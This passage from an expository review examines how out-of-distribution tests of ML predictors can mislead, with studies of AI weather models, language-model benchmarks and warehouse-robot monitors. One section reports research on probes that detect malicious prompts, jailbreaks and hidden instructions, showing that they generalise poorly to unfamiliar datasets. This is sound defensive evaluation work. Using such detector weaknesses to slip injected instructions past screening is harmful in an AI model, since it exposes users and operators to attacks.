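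Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on five versions of global data from 1979 to 2015. The first was the full data set. To simulate a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but absent from the record, the second left out every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data in total. The third, a control, left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. The other two each left out strong storms from only one ocean region, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained the model on each version five times, from different random starting points,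 and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength, while the version trained without strong storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, while every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet it did about as well as the others on ordinary weather and weak storms, so its routine scores did not reveal the problem.

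The versions trained without one ocean's strong storms did much better. They forecast that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, their forecasts matched the full version's for 3 of the 13 storms.

A tester who had held out only the Atlantic storms could have concluded that the model copes with unprecedented storms, and one who had held out strong storms everywhere would have concluded the opposite. The results make sense if we ask what related storms remained in the training data:

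| Storms in the training data | Same mechanism as the test storms? | Similar strength? | Enough to forecast Category 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tropical cyclones | Yes | No | No |
| Deep storms outside the tropics | No | Yes | No |
| Strong tropical cyclones in other oceans | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The version without strong tropical cyclones still had storms of the first two types in its training data, but having both did not help. Storms outside the tropics can reach equally low pressures, but they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Pressure and wind are therefore related differently in the two. The version without Atlantic storms may also have partly succeeded because it kept most of its strong examples, since the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the storms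 that the global deletion removed.

### Local records

Natural events used as tests need similar care. In April 2024 the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data of the leading AI weather models was 33 mm, yet two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that had brought as much rain or more, so the forecasts were not clear evidence of extrapolation. They then trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which such storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, although it still got the pattern of winds and pressure right.

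The researchers call this "translocation", learning from stronger events in other places, and find no evidence that GraphCast extrapolated from weaker events near Dubai. The experiment shows that rainfall elsewhere in the training data affects the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because it capped the rain instead of deleting the storms. GraphCast therefore learned from the altered data that very moist air never brings more than 30 mm, which might have suppressed an ability to extrapolate that the original model had.

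Later evidence is more favourable to AI forecasts of records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that many reported failures came from judging models that issue a single forecast. Training such a model to minimise squared error pushes its forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, so it understates extremes. Wessel and colleagues tested models that issue many forecasts at once, and found that 9 to 17% of record heat values lay above every forecast from the AI model WeatherNext 2, compared with 39 to 45% for the leading physics-based system. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found an advantage for AI on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. For tropical cyclones, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast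 the Extremes?*, found that the best AI models predict the path better than the physics-based system but still underestimate peak winds.

These results do not overturn the deletion experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge, a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in a model's global training data, and none of the three studies retrained a model with all such conditions removed. The argument about averages doesn't explain the failure either, because it applies equally to the full and control versions of FourCastNet, which did forecast the strong storms. But FourCastNet is an older model that produces single forecasts, and newer models might extrapolate better in the same experiment.

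### Unseen questions in language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models usually hold out individual questions rather than whole regimes, and "unseen" can mean even less there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning on four sets of questions, three in mathematics and one from Spanish medical exams. They trained one copy of the model on the official training questions and another, the "oracle", on the test questions themselves. Then they compared the two copies on the test questions:

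oracle performance gap = (oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) / oracle's score

The gap measures how much a model gains from having trained on the test questions. On the MATH benchmark, the larger model's oracle answered 74.00% of the test questions correctly and the ordinary copy 74.04%, a gap of −0.05%. Across all four benchmarks and both model sizes, the gap was between about −0.8% and 1.1%. It was much larger under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. On MATH, the larger model scored 64.2% after training on the test questions and 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training questions, a gap of about 35%.

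Chen and colleagues suggest that the test questions largely repeat the structure of the training questions, so success on unseen questions no longer separates good generalisation from poor. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning mainly brought out skills the model already had, and that it is a poor way to memorise answers. In that case, the gap would be close to zero even if the test questions were quite different from the training questions. The larger model already scored 68.8% on MATH before any of this training, and a tenth of the training questions was enough to raise its score to 73.6%. Under either explanation, the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that generalises from one that trained on the test.

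The researchers then trained two models on 2,000 closely related problems and sorted the remaining 42,785 into five groups by how far their meaning was from those 2,000. They measured this distance with a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. In the closest group, training raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.25 percentage points. The gain shrank with each group and became a loss of 2.5 points in the farthest. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each group supplied only 80 test problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and could be chance. The steady decline in both models is more convincing, and an average over all five groups would have hidden it.

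### Ways of measuring newness

The most common measure of newness is distance in feature space, as in the maps of compounds and the groups of maths problems. A tester can calculate it before the test because it needs no outcomes, and researchers have tried something similar with kinds of lie to predict where a lie detector will work. But the result depends on the features, so the same compound can be new to one model but not to another. Most models in the materials study described an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, which places magnesium near its relatives. The language model started with each element's name as ordinary text. This may be why it was the worst model on most of the held-out elements it was tested on, even though it did as well as boosted trees on a random split.

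Checking one feature at a time can also miss a new combination. Before the Dubai storm, the humidity and the northward wind were each within the range of the local training data, but air that moist had never arrived there on a wind that strong. A tester can in principle check combinations too, but this is difficult with hundreds of features.

Even a good distance measure does not show whether the old rule still applies. Chen and colleagues rewrote maths problems so that they stated a false rule and asked for the answer under that rule. This barely altered the wording but changed the correct method. One problem defined speed as time divided by distance and asked for the speed of a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours. The model answered 60, which is the answer under the usual definition. The larger model's accuracy was 41.2% on such problems, compared with 74.8% on standard ones.

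This weakness is serious for failure predictors because a new failure may lie close to the successful episodes in the training data. For example, a distance measure based on the dispatcher's map would classify the empty parcel as a familiar delivery.

A model can also fail on events within its training range. Sun and colleagues examined five storms outside the tropics that each dropped 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data included such storms with up to 126 mm, but GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for these five. The researchers attribute the low forecasts to how rare such storms are in the training data and to the model's tendency to smooth out small-scale detail.

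A tester can also train a second classifier to tell held-out episodes from training episodes. If it does no better than chance on fresh episodes, the two sets are alike, at least to that classifier, and the test is close to an in-distribution one. If it separates them perfectly, the sets differ, but the difference may be irrelevant. Checking for magnesium separates the magnesium compounds from the rest without error, yet the training data covered 76% of them. In the warehouse, a new camera with a slightly brighter picture would be enough for perfect separation. A robot monitor's new tasks may be just as easy to recognise and still contain only old kinds of failure. The classifier also uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in outcomes when the inputs look the same, as when packages with the same grip readings now contain glass instead of clothing.

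Comparing causal mechanisms comes closest to what testers want to know. It explains why deep storms outside the tropics did not help with tropical cyclones, which comparing pressures alone would not have shown. But testers cannot make this comparison for a failure whose mechanism nobody understands yet. A shared mechanism may not be enough either, since weak tropical cyclones work in broadly the same way as strong ones, yet training on the weak ones did not enable FourCastNet to forecast the strong ones.

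Deleting the suspected relatives from the training data and retraining, as in the storm experiment and in Xiao and Tadano's work, avoids some of these problems because it directly measures how much a predictor depended on those relatives. But retraining takes a lot of computation. Each of the 25 versions of FourCastNet took about seven days to train on four graphics processors. The method also tests only the relatives that someone thought to delete.

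### Could anything have passed?

A critic may object that a tester can always make a regime look new by deleting more data, and that with enough deletions every predictor will fail, which makes the test uninformative. Some tests are impossible to pass. Li and colleagues note that a model which represents each element by an arbitrary code cannot, even in principle, generalise to an element missing from its training data.

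The remedy is to find out what score was attainable. In the storm experiment, the full and control versions showed that the same kind of model could forecast Category 5 storms when its training data included strong storms. The control also showed that losing a quarter of the data did not cause the failure. The oracle in Chen and colleagues' study likewise shows what score was attainable.

The engineer could also add half of the crushed-package episodes to the training data and test the retrained monitor on the other half. If it scored only 0.60, either the robot's sensors would contain little information about crushing or the monitor would be unable to use it. She could then conclude little about generalisation from a low score with crushed packages held out. If it scored 0.95, her original 0.93 would mean that holding out the regime had barely lowered the monitor's score. The monitor might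 have learned something general about damage, or the dented boxes in its training data might have been very similar to crushed packages. To separate these explanations, she could hold out the dented boxes as well, and in a control run remove the same number of unrelated episodes instead. A fall to 0.70 only in the first run would show that her result had depended on the dented boxes.

The 0.93 would still be useful if it came from interpolation, which is often what users need. A good representation can also place an apparently new case among familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained boosted trees on about 1,200 compounds made from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, and held out each metal in turn. R² was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split. For someone who wants energies for a missing metal of this sort, it doesn't matter whether the method counts as interpolation.

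Whether the same holds for the engineer depends on how closely the next failure resembles her training data. She can estimate this for crushed packages because she has a thousand episodes of them. She has none for the thirteenth regime, so she has to judge from what she knows about the robot and the warehouse whether anything in her training data will resemble it as closely as dented boxes resemble crushed packages.

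## How does the verdict change with the unit that is held out?

The held-out unit is the group of episodes that a tester never splits between training and test. The engineer was changing this unit when she considered holding out dented boxes along with crushed packages. The unit can be a single episode, a failure regime, a family of related regimes, or everything recorded in one warehouse. The same learning method and records can give a different score for each choice of unit.

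Sometimes the difference is small. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) tests a neural network that recognises people's activities from motion sensors. The network scored 0.967 out of 1 with a random split, which can put recordings of the same person in both training and test. It scored 0.935 when all of a person's recordings stayed on the same side of the split. New people probably move much like the people in the training data, while new sources of text can differ far more from the text used in training.

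### Malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets

Companies use classifiers to catch malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. Malicious prompts include requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training) and instructions hidden in emails or documents the model reads. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained on these activations, scored how likely each prompt was to be malicious.

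Ordinary cross-validation divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. Fomin compared this with holding out whole datasets, and then whole categories of datasets. Two of the 18 datasets had the same instructions and the same kind of attack, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out.

| Kept out of training | AUROC |
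|---|---|
| A random fifth of the prompts | 0.996 |
| One whole dataset | 0.912 |
| One whole category of datasets | about 0.88 |

A random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one 1 time in 250 under cross-validation and 1 time in 11 when whole datasets were held out. On the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, the rate was only about 1 in 330 (an AUC of 0.997), because those prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

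The choice of held-out unit also changed how probes on some language models ranked. Under cross-validation, probes on two small Qwen models scored 0.998, slightly above the probe on Llama. With whole datasets held out, they scored 0.845 and 0.829, well below the Llama probe.

For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin also compared accuracy, the share of prompts classified correctly:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it held out | Gap in points |
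|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, so the gaps are approximate. Enron contains only ordinary business emails, so its gap is a rise in the share wrongly flagged, from 0.8% to 17.4%.

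The AUROC of 0.912 has a narrow 95% interval (0.911 to 0.915), but that interval reflects only sampling error. Accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% across the 17 held-out datasets.

### How a dataset reveals its label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A probe could learn, for example, that text formatted like an Enron email is benign.

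Fomin tested whether such shortcuts were available by training another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The activations therefore contain this information, but the result doesn't show that the malicious-prompt probe used it. Single-label datasets explain at most part of the drop in accuracy, because holding out the dataset still lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts.

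Fomin then looked for features whose importance depended on a particular dataset. This analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A probe gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin left out each dataset i in turn, retrained the probe, and compared the new weight with the original one:

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j(without i) / w_j(with all datasets)

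Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. If the weight stays near 2.0 whichever dataset is left out, retention is close to 1. If it falls to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, retention is 0.03. Fomin found a feature with retention that low. Negative retention means that the feature switched from being evidence of malice to being evidence of innocence, or the reverse.

Fomin classed features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which covered 14 (28%) of the 50 most heavily weighted features. With a cut-off of 0.3 the share would be 14%, and with 0.7 it would be 56%. Six of the 14 features below 0.5 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they would have looked like good features in a simple check of that difference.

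However, low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a genuine sign of that attack will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

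Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including training a network so that its features don't reveal the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the attack categories, and setting shortcut features to zero. They changed overall accuracy on held-out datasets by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference overall. So some of the information that identifies datasets also seems to help identify attacks, which would make it hard to remove one without the other. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

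### Holding out whole categories

Holding out a whole category also removes the datasets most similar to the one being tested, as Xiao and Tadano did with chemical elements. For direct requests for harmful material, this lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category have similar activations, so training on one had improved the probe's accuracy on the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

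This does not show that the probe can detect jailbreaks in general. Accuracy was already only about 70% for jailbreaks and 62% for hidden instructions when single datasets were held out, so the probe may have gained little from training on the other datasets in the same category. Holding out the related datasets as well can even improve accuracy, which rose by 9.9 points on one dataset of emails with hidden instructions.

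A category can also be a poor unit to hold out if its members share their surface form with the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three attack types were held out of training. The prompts come from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts in the random split had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. Holding out attack types reveals much of the problem, but a new attack type written from an old template may still be easier to detect than one from a new source.

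By contrast, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from unfamiliar families, with no false alarms, when each of four families was held out in turn. The detector may have learned a mechanism that the families share. But the benign prompts came from a random split of one collection, so it could instead have learned what those prompts look like and flagged everything else. Holding out a source of benign prompts too would test this second explanation.

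### A larger replication

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the dataset test on the same language model, using Fomin's 18 datasets and 11 more, for a total of 168,440 prompts. It compared five probe designs. The simplest read the activations at a single position in the prompt, as Fomin's did, while others combined many positions. Under cross-validation, the simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.998. With whole datasets held out, the best design had an average AUROC of 0.918 over the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts.

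The 0.918 is close to Fomin's 0.912 partly by coincidence. Fomin's figure pools prompts from all 17 datasets, while 0.918 is an average of seven AUROCs. The 0.918 also comes from a different design than the 0.998, and the design that scored 0.998 averaged only 0.814. As a replication, the study supports a large gap but not its exact size. It is also not independent, because it shares an author, a language model and many datasets with the original.

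David and colleagues also measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at 0.5, as it would be if a company deployed a probe without adjusting it to each new source. Accuracy fell from over 99% under cross-validation to between 77.5% and 82.1%, depending on the design. This measure covers all 29 datasets, including the 22 with only one label, for which AUROC is undefined.

It also revealed failures that an average AUROC would have missed. On one dataset of 2,500 harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, every probe design was right less than 3% of the time, so each would have raised a false alarm on nearly every conversation. On another harmless tool-use dataset, one design was right 0.2% of the time and another 99.9%. Accuracy varied more with the choice of held-out dataset than with the probe design.

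Even when the researchers reset the threshold for each held-out dataset so that exactly 1% of benign prompts caused a false alarm, the simplest probe detected an average of only 38.9% of malicious prompts, compared with 97.4% under cross-validation. The test favoured the probe, because setting the threshold this way requires labelled prompts from the new source.

The verdict on a held-out dataset also depends on which other datasets are used for training. On OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary requests, the simplest probe was right 98.0% of the time in Fomin's study and 60.9% in the replication, which used more training datasets. The two studies trained their probes somewhat differently, so the added datasets may not explain the whole gap.

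### Predicting training runs

Which of two methods performs better sometimes depends on the unit that is held out. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how language models progress during training. Each forecast uses the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest of its curve, usually the loss, a measure of the model's errors. A good forecast would let researchers stop unpromising runs early.

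Researchers often train models in sweeps, groups of runs that differ only in settings such as model size or learning rate (how strongly each update changes the model). Zhao and colleagues tested two simple predictors on 100 runs from Marin, an open project for building language models. The nearest-neighbour predictor finds the five past runs that began most like the new one and averages how they continued. The average-shape predictor applies the average continuation of all past runs. For comparison, they asked general-purpose language models to make the same forecasts without training on past runs. The best of these, Claude Opus 5, had an average error of 0.150.

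| Past runs available for training | Nearest-neighbour error | Average-shape error | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister runs included | 0.105 | 0.182 | 0.105 |
| Sister runs removed | 0.165 | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| Whole source removed | 0.354 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The better of the two trained predictors beats the language model when sister runs are in the training set, but loses to it when they are not. The nearest-neighbour predictor gets worse by the most without sister runs, because it works by copying closely related runs. The average-shape predictor's performance hardly changes, but it is worse than the language model either way.

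The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% intervals are wide: 0.076 to 0.141 for the trained predictor with sister runs, 0.112 to 0.227 without them, and 0.106 to 0.200 for Claude Opus 5. Zhao and colleagues also picked the better predictor in each row after seeing the results, which favors the trained predictors. However, a small language model that they trained on past runs had an error of 0.123 with sister runs removed, so a trained predictor can still be the more accurate one under the stricter split. But about half of that model's 918 training runs were more loosely related to a test run.

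In the first row, the trained predictors also had information from sister runs that Claude Opus 5 did not have. When the researchers added curves from sister runs to the prompt of another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its error on a smaller set of Marin runs was 0.108. So the trained predictors' advantage in the first row may come mostly from the sister runs rather than the prediction method.

Zhao and colleagues show how random variation between training runs can distort these comparisons. They trained a larger predictor called NCPL under the same three conditions and measured its skill on five groups of test runs, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value. Its skill was 0.79 with sister runs in training, 0.28 without them, and 0.46 with the whole source removed. Most of the gap between 0.28 and 0.46 came from randomness in training. For three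 of the five groups, the last two conditions used exactly the same training data, because removing the sister runs had already left no runs from those sources. When the researchers averaged the two versions' errors for those groups, the figures became 0.37 and 0.39. Anyone comparing held-out units should therefore retrain the predictor several times under each split, as Sun and colleagues did with their weather model.

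The study also includes a direct test of failure prediction, on 100 runs that failed and 200 that did not. A conventional classifier trained with the test source held out had an AUROC of 0.72 when 2% of the run remained before the failure, and 0.65 when 10% remained. The best language models did about as well, at 0.74 and 0.67.

### Which unit fits which claim?

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, recommends deciding first what will be new when the system is in use, and then choosing the split. For the warehouse monitor, this might give:

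| Claim about the monitor | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| It will work next week on known failures | Whole days of episodes |
| It will work on another robot of the same model | Every episode from one robot |
| It will work in another warehouse | Every episode from one warehouse |
| It will catch a new kind of failure | A failure regime and its close relatives |
| It will catch a new kind of failure in another warehouse | Both the regime with its relatives and the warehouse |

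Holding out a larger unit does not always hold out the smaller ones. If a warehouse is held out, dropped boxes stay in the training data when robots elsewhere also drop them, and if dropped boxes are held out, the warehouse's cameras, lighting and floor stay in. Fomin makes a similar point about an earlier detector, TaskTracker, whose developers held out types of attack but trained and tested within the same datasets.

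The most informative split depends on which records a laboratory has, so it is not always the strictest one. A laboratory partway through a sweep already has some finished sister runs, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that laboratories train forecasters on their own records. The relevant error is 0.105 for that use and 0.188 for a laboratory with no records of its own.

Larger units also leave fewer tests. Fomin's data contain about 105,000 prompts but only 17 datasets, and the category test covers only three categories of attack. If the units are exchangeable, the chance that the next one scores below all those tested so far is 1 in 18 for datasets and 1 in 4 for attack categories. Holding out categories comes closer to testing the claim about new kinds of attack, but three categories provide little evidence about a fourth.

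### Can the test be harsher than deployment?

A classifier's overall accuracy can still be high if most of the prompts it meets come from familiar sources. Suppose 90% of traffic resembles the training data and 10% comes from a new source. With the two accuracies for Mosscap, 99.5% and 79.4%, overall accuracy would be about 97.5%. This is a fair estimate of average performance if the proportions are right, but it is less reassuring for security because attackers can choose to send the unfamiliar prompts.

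Holding out a large source also changes the amount and mixture of training data. *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (2026) has records from six sources, one of which, LTPP, is much larger than the others. Holding out LTPP leaves only 878 training records. Holding out any other source leaves a training set at least 69% of which comes from LTPP. A low score could therefore be due to too little training data, or too much from one source, as well as to the novelty of the test source.

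Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem in another set of Marin runs, in which existing models had been adapted to new data. All 100 test runs belonged to one sweep, and removing it left the two simple predictors with only two runs to learn from. The better predictor's error rose from 0.004 to 0.214, more than twice the error from repeating the last value. When they removed the whole source and trained on other sources instead, the error was 0.081. Removing only the sweep was supposed to be the milder split, but it gave the worse result because it left so little training data. A control like the one in the storm experiment can measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from lost data.

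The test can also be too lenient. Fomin notes that holding out datasets understates the problem when their creators used similar methods. In the paper's own list, two of the replication's Python programming datasets have the same source repository, so holding out one left prompts from that repository in training. The simplest probe correctly classified 99.9% of one and 99.1% of the other. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of prompts, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Fomin expects removing these copies to widen the gap between cross-validation and the dataset test.

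## Does success on one unfamiliar test set carry over to another?

Holding out each dataset in turn, as Fomin did with malicious prompts, shows how much a predictor's score varies from one dataset to another. A tester with only one unfamiliar test set has to hope that its result carries over to others. If the score carries over, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.93 on crushed packages would get about 0.93 on the next regime too. If only the ranking carries over, the better of two monitors on crushed packages would also be the better one elsewhere, even if both did worse. A ranking is enough for choosing between monitors but not for deciding whether to rely on the one chosen.

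Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, compared language models on many unfamiliar test sets at once. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar", for example. The researchers kept only pairs in which the second sentence either followed from the first or contradicted it, so guessing gets 50%. They took seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, and trained each on 128 examples from a single dataset. They then tested it on seven other datasets. These are the average accuracies over three training runs for the largest model of each family, trained on the dataset SNLI:

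| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General examples | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Cases where simple rules of thumb fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Examples that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
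| WNLI | Questions about what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Similar wording, often with different meanings | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT's accuracy on MNLI suggests that it learned the task, but its accuracy on PAWS suggests that it was guessing. A model that mostly compared the words in the two sentences might produce this pattern, though the accuracies alone cannot prove that OPT did so. The ranking did not carry over either, since OPT was 16 points ahead on SciTail but 20 points behind on PAWS.

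### Accuracy on the line

Earlier evidence had been much more encouraging. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, on familiar data and on data from a new source. When one accuracy was plotted against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy on familiar data explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later remake of the test set. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on images from later years. Old and new types of model often lay on the same line, as did partly trained models and models trained on less data.

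If this held everywhere, a model that did better on one new test set would also do better on the others, and an in-distribution test would be enough to choose between models.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such lines can arise. The examples of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, and the clouds also shift in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

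probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

The probit function converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old data gets about 87.5% on the new data, and one with 80% gets about 72%. Both do worse, but their order stays the same. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses.

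The proof therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction for the shift that breaks the pattern. A shortcut that stops working has a similar effect without an adversary, because the feature that changes is the one the classifier uses.

The researchers also found exceptions in real data. In one benchmark, models look for tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Teney, Lin and colleagues later found several real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data.

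Even if the line were perfect, the engineer would have to test several monitors on the thirteenth regime before she could draw it, because its slope differs from one new distribution to another. Until then, she could at most predict which monitor would do best there.

Ordinary accuracy also poorly predicts how well a model recognises unfamiliar inputs, an ability some monitors rely on to raise an alarm. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines this ability in many versions of an image classifier. Up to the standard version's accuracy of about 76%, more accurate versions tended to detect unfamiliar images better (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, more accurate versions tended to do very slightly worse (-0.08).

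### Removing the effect of ordinary accuracy

Scores on two unfamiliar test sets may rise together during training simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether anything else connected the scores, so they used partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together once the effect of a third has been removed. The calculation has four steps:

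1. Save the model at many points during training, called checkpoints, and measure its accuracy on the familiar test set and on every unfamiliar one.
2. For each unfamiliar test set, fit a curve that predicts the accuracy there from the familiar accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint. The difference, or residual, is how much better or worse the model did than its familiar accuracy would suggest.
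4. Correlate the residuals of one unfamiliar test set with those of another.

Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and two unfamiliar test sets, A and B:

| Familiar accuracy | A: actual | A: predicted | A: residual | B: actual | B: predicted | B: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 55% | +2 | 48% | 50% | -2 |
| 70% | 63% | 65% | -2 | 57% | 55% | +2 |
| 80% | 73% | 75% | -2 | 62% | 60% | +2 |
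| 90% | 87% | 85% | +2 | 63% | 65% | -2 |

Both scores rise throughout training, and their ordinary correlation is 0.87. But whenever the model does better than predicted on A, it does worse than predicted on B, so the partial correlation is -1. Picking the checkpoint with the best residual on A would have given one of the worst residuals on B.

In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found strong positive partial correlations for some pairs of test sets and negative ones for others. The sign for the same pair could differ between models. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and they were similar whether the training examples came from SNLI or MNLI.

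The correlations are weaker evidence than the accuracies. Each correlation comes from three training runs, so some of the changes of sign may be chance. OPT's accuracy was close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so its variation there may be mostly noise, which would not correlate with results on other test sets. The method also compares checkpoints of one model, while a tester usually wants to compare different predictors. The study covers only one task, and the researchers could not establish whether the test sets were in the models' original training data. The results give no reason to expect that an unusually good result on one test set will carry over to another, but they don't show that it never does.

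### Test sets with the same shortcuts

Success on one unfamiliar test set may not carry over to another if the first rewards the same shortcut as the training data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in images, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube as treatment, after diagnosis. A classifier that relies on tubes would also do well at a new hospital whose images came from treated patients, but it would miss the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

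Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many standard benchmarks have this flaw. They derive conditions under which new data can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. The main idea, stated in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the link between the shortcut and the label must be reversed or much weaker in the new data. ColoredMNIST meets this condition because its designers reversed the link between colour and digit. When the conditions hold, accuracy no longer follows the line. Accuracy still follows the line on most of the benchmarks that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

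Miller and colleagues may be right that accuracy on many new datasets follows ordinary accuracy, but one explanation is that the shortcuts in the training data still work in those datasets. Such a benchmark is a fair test for someone whose future data will preserve the shortcuts too. But if accuracy on a benchmark does not follow ordinary accuracy, that does not prove the benchmark tests for shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrongly labelled training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on new data.

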